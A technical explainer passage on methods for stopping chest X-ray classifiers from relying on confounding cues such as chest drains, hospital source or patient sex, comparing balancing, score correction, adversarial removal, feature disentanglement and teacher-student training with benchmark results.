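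Balancing the data leaves the marker and the scanner signature in the images, where another classifier can still detect them. They may even still help the network predict the labels if the hospitals define pneumonia differently.

Balancing three hospitals, two views and five machines at once gives 30 combinations, each of which needs both sick and healthy patients. Balancing also requires good records, and the records can be wrong. Arias-Londoño and colleagues had to check patients' positions by hand because of errors in the file headers. Pedersen and colleagues found that PadChest contained conflicting entries for some patients' sex, duplicate images and a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

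Recording the view is useful even without balancing, because results can then be reported separately for each view, showing differences that a single average would hide. When Arias-Londoño and colleagues separated their masked films by view, the F1 score for COVID-19 was 0.83 on AP films and 0.66 on PA films. They suspected that the network had too few PA examples, since 79% of the COVID-19 test films were AP.

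Synthetic films could fill some gaps, but the RoentMod retraining added diseases to films and did not balance hospitals.

### Correcting the score afterwards

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the data skewed and correct the network's output. If a film gets a score *r* and comes from a group with prevalence π_g, the corrected score *r′* is given by:

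log [*r′* / (1 − *r′*)] = log [*r* / (1 − *r*)] − log [π_g / (1 − π_g)] + log [π* / (1 − π*)]

This subtracts the group's own log odds and adds those of a reference prevalence, π*, that is the same for every group.

Suppose 75% of films with a chest drain show a pneumothorax, as do 25% of films without a drain. With π* set to 50%, a score of 0.6 on a film with a drain becomes 0.33, and a score of 0.4 on a film without a drain becomes 0.67. The second film now ranks higher because its original score was high for a film without a drain.

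Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group, weighting the films so that the disease was equally common in both. On CheXpert films showing pneumothorax without a chest drain or healthy lungs with one, the correction raised a DenseNet-121's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73. On films where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73.

The network had therefore learned something about the lungs, but the drain had more influence on its predictions. The correction seems to have been too strong for MedSigLIP, a large pretrained model, whose AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on the misleading films but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on the others.

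The test set had only 100 films, and another network had supplied most of the drain labels. Using the method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Hospitals can check for a drain or record the scanner model, but they can't do the same for a cue that nobody has identified.

### Training a network to discard the cue

Other methods try to remove the cue from the network's features. In **adversarial removal**, two classifiers compete over the same features:

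1. An encoder, the main part of the network, converts the film into features.
2. One classifier predicts the disease from them, and another, the adversary, predicts the hospital.
3. Training adjusts the adversary to predict the hospital as well as it can.
4. Training adjusts the encoder to help the disease classifier and hinder the adversary, by minimising *L*_disease − λ*L*_hospital. Here *L* is each classifier's penalty, and λ sets how much weight to give to removing the hospital.

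Ideally, the adversary ends up guessing. But even if it does, a new classifier may still find the hospital in the features.

Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, pretrained a ResNet-18 on NIH and CheXpert films without disease labels, with and without an adversary. A new linear classifier then identified which collection a film came from 98.9% of the time without the adversary and 85.0% with it, where guessing would give 50%.

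A pneumonia classifier built on these features did no better with the adversary. Its average AUC on RSNA films fell from 0.78 to 0.72 with it, and the results varied much more between training runs. The RSNA films are a subset of the NIH's, so this is not really an external test, although Bouaziz and Chebouba treat RSNA as a new hospital. On CheXpert, the AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.80, but the test set had only eight pneumonia films. The pneumonia classifier also learned from NIH films alone, so the difference between collections could not have helped it even without the adversary. The experiment is better evidence that the cue is hard to erase than that erasing it doesn't help.

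**Feature separation** instead divides the features into two parts, *z*₁ and *z*₂. One classifier predicts the disease from *z*₁, and another predicts the confounder from *z*₂. This alone would not keep information about the hospital out of *z*₁, so the training loss also penalizes statistical dependence between the two parts. Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, proposed feature separation for detectors trained on pooled collections.

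There are several ways to calculate the penalty:

- **Distance correlation** measures how far apart each pair of films is in *z*₁ and in *z*₂. The penalty is high if films that are far apart in one tend to be far apart in the other, and zero only if the two parts are independent.
- **Mutual information** measures how much one part reveals about the other. A method called MINE estimates it with an extra network that learns to distinguish real pairs of *z*₁ and *z*₂, taken from the same film, from shuffled pairs. This network needs many updates of its own, which makes training slow.
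- **Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) measures how different two distributions are.

### The 2026 benchmark

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared these methods on three tasks. The first was classifying handwritten digits, with line thickness as the confounder. The second was detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the confounder. The third was detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial filter as the confounder.

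In the main experiment, the confounder matched the label in 95% of training images, but in only 5% of images in the hardest test. The table gives the CheXpert results. The third column shows how accurately a simple classifier predicted sex from the disease features, where 50% is chance.

| Training method | AUC with the association reversed | Sex readable from disease features | Training time (minutes) |
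|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Balancing by repeating rare combinations | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversary | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversary and balancing | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| MINE | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| MINE and balancing | 0.84 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD and balancing | 0.77 | 60% | 1 |

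Balancing alone recovered nearly all the lost performance, although the network's disease features still revealed the patient's sex. The log-odds formula predicts this. The best of the more complicated methods made sex nearly impossible to predict from those features but improved the AUC by only 0.01, well within the variation between runs. The more complicated methods may have had a larger advantage on the eye scans. With the association reversed, balancing alone reached an AUC of 0.90 and distance correlation with balancing reached 0.98, though the result for balancing alone varied a lot.

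An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), also tested sex and fluid around the lungs. MINE did clearly better than balancing there when the association was reversed (0.88 against 0.80), so the ranking of the best methods seems to depend on experimental details.

Balancing the data before trying to remove a cue can keep the network from losing the disease signal too. If sex matches the diagnosis in 95% of training films, a feature that detects the disease perfectly also predicts sex with 95% accuracy, so an adversary or a dependence penalty will discourage the network from learning that feature. In balanced data, the same feature does not predict sex. This may explain why distance correlation improved from 0.49 to 0.85 with balancing, but not why MINE did well without it.

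A more basic problem with MMD is that Müller and Berens used it to make the distributions of *z*₁ and *z*₂ alike, and features with the same distribution can still be completely dependent. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ were identical for every film, the penalty would be zero. Müller and Berens suggest instead that MMD performed poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

The benefit also depended on how strongly the confounder was associated with the label. On the digits, no method helped much until the confounder matched the label in more than 85% of images. When it matched in 98%, the best methods raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. On CheXpert, several methods already helped when it matched in 70% to 85% of images.

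Each of these experiments had one known, labelled confounder, which was sex for the X-rays. They did not test whether the methods can remove a hospital's signature or improve results at a new hospital.

### A teacher trained on clean films

Boland and colleagues use a small set of films without the cue, rather than labels for it. They first train a "teacher" network on these films and freeze it. A "student" network then learns from the remaining films, in which the cue is associated with the diagnosis. Probes attached to several layers of both networks predict the disease, and the student's training loss includes a penalty for any difference between its probes' predictions and the teacher's. This penalty discourages the student from becoming confident in an early layer, as networks tended to do with added noise.

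In the main experiment, the teacher had 20% of the CheXpert films, and the planted cue matched the diagnosis perfectly in the student's films. The table gives AUCs for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR films without a planted cue. It also gives the gap in sensitivity between films where the cue agreed with the diagnosis and films where it disagreed.

| Planted cue | External AUC, ordinary training | External AUC, with teacher | Sensitivity gap, ordinary training | Sensitivity gap, with teacher |
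|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.46 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Fixed square | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Moving square | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The students did about as well as a network trained entirely on films without planted cues, which had an external AUC of 0.74. Guiding only the final output was much less effective, with sensitivity gaps of 0.42 to 0.83, which supports intervening in earlier layers. However, the comparison tables leave out the teacher, so it is unclear how much the students gained from the other 80% of the films.

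The teacher's films need to be quite clean. When the noise or the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's pneumothorax films and none of its healthy ones, the student did noticeably worse. The moving square did little harm even at 15%. Boland and colleagues advise removing the most obvious cues first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos. The teacher can be trained on films from another hospital, but it then needs more of them.

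All of these cues were artificial. The "clean" films had no planted noise or squares, but they may still have shown chest drains, and a teacher model that had learned to rely on drains could pass that reliance on to its student.

### What researchers have to know in advance

| Method | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lung mask | Knowledge of where the disease appears | The cue is also inside the lungs |
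| Balancing | A label for the cue on every training film | Some combination of cue and diagnosis has no films |
| Adversary or feature separation | A label for the cue on the training films | The cue and the disease nearly always occur together |
| Score correction | A label for the cue, including on new patients' films | The label is missing or wrong |
| Teacher | A small set of films without the cue | Nobody recognises the cue, so it stays in the clean set |

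If source and diagnosis coincide completely in the training data, no training penalty can separate them, because any feature that predicts the disease predicts the source equally well. Removing the information about the source would also remove the information about the disease. Separating them requires new images or knowledge from outside the dataset.

Some methods try to work without labels for the shortcut. Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains it again with more weight on the films it got wrong, on the assumption that the shortcut failed on those. This didn't help when Boland and colleagues tested it with noise that matched the diagnosis in 95% of films, where the sensitivity gap was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for ordinary training. They had not tuned the method for their data, so it might do better elsewhere.

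Removing one known cue can also leave others. Müller and Berens point out that a network may then switch to a different shortcut.

### When the cue carries clinical information

One objection to all these remedies is that some of the cues are medically informative. A portable film usually means a sicker patient, and Rafferty and Rajan note that pacemakers in CheXpert act as proxies for chronic heart disease. A network that ignores such cues may make worse predictions. Boland and colleagues criticise feature separation for assuming that the unwanted features are unrelated to the disease.

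Confounders such as the use of a portable X-ray machine can carry real information about the patient, but the doctor usually has it already. Someone who orders a portable X-ray knows that the patient can't stand, and may count that fact twice if the network's score also reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues gave a similar warning about patient records. If the score is meant to include the patient's circumstances, developers can enter them as separate, visible inputs. They can also account for a hospital's disease prevalence explicitly by setting π* in Kina and Petersen's formula to the local rate.

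The objection is stronger for information that changes how the lungs look. Arias-Londoño and colleagues warn that blood normally shifts towards the top of the lungs when a patient lies down, and that this can be mistaken for congestion. A network that could not detect the view might make this mistake more often. This is a reason to balance the diagnosis within each view instead of erasing the view from the features. The network can then use the view to interpret the lungs without treating a portable film as evidence of disease. Developers can check this by testing the network on portable films alone.
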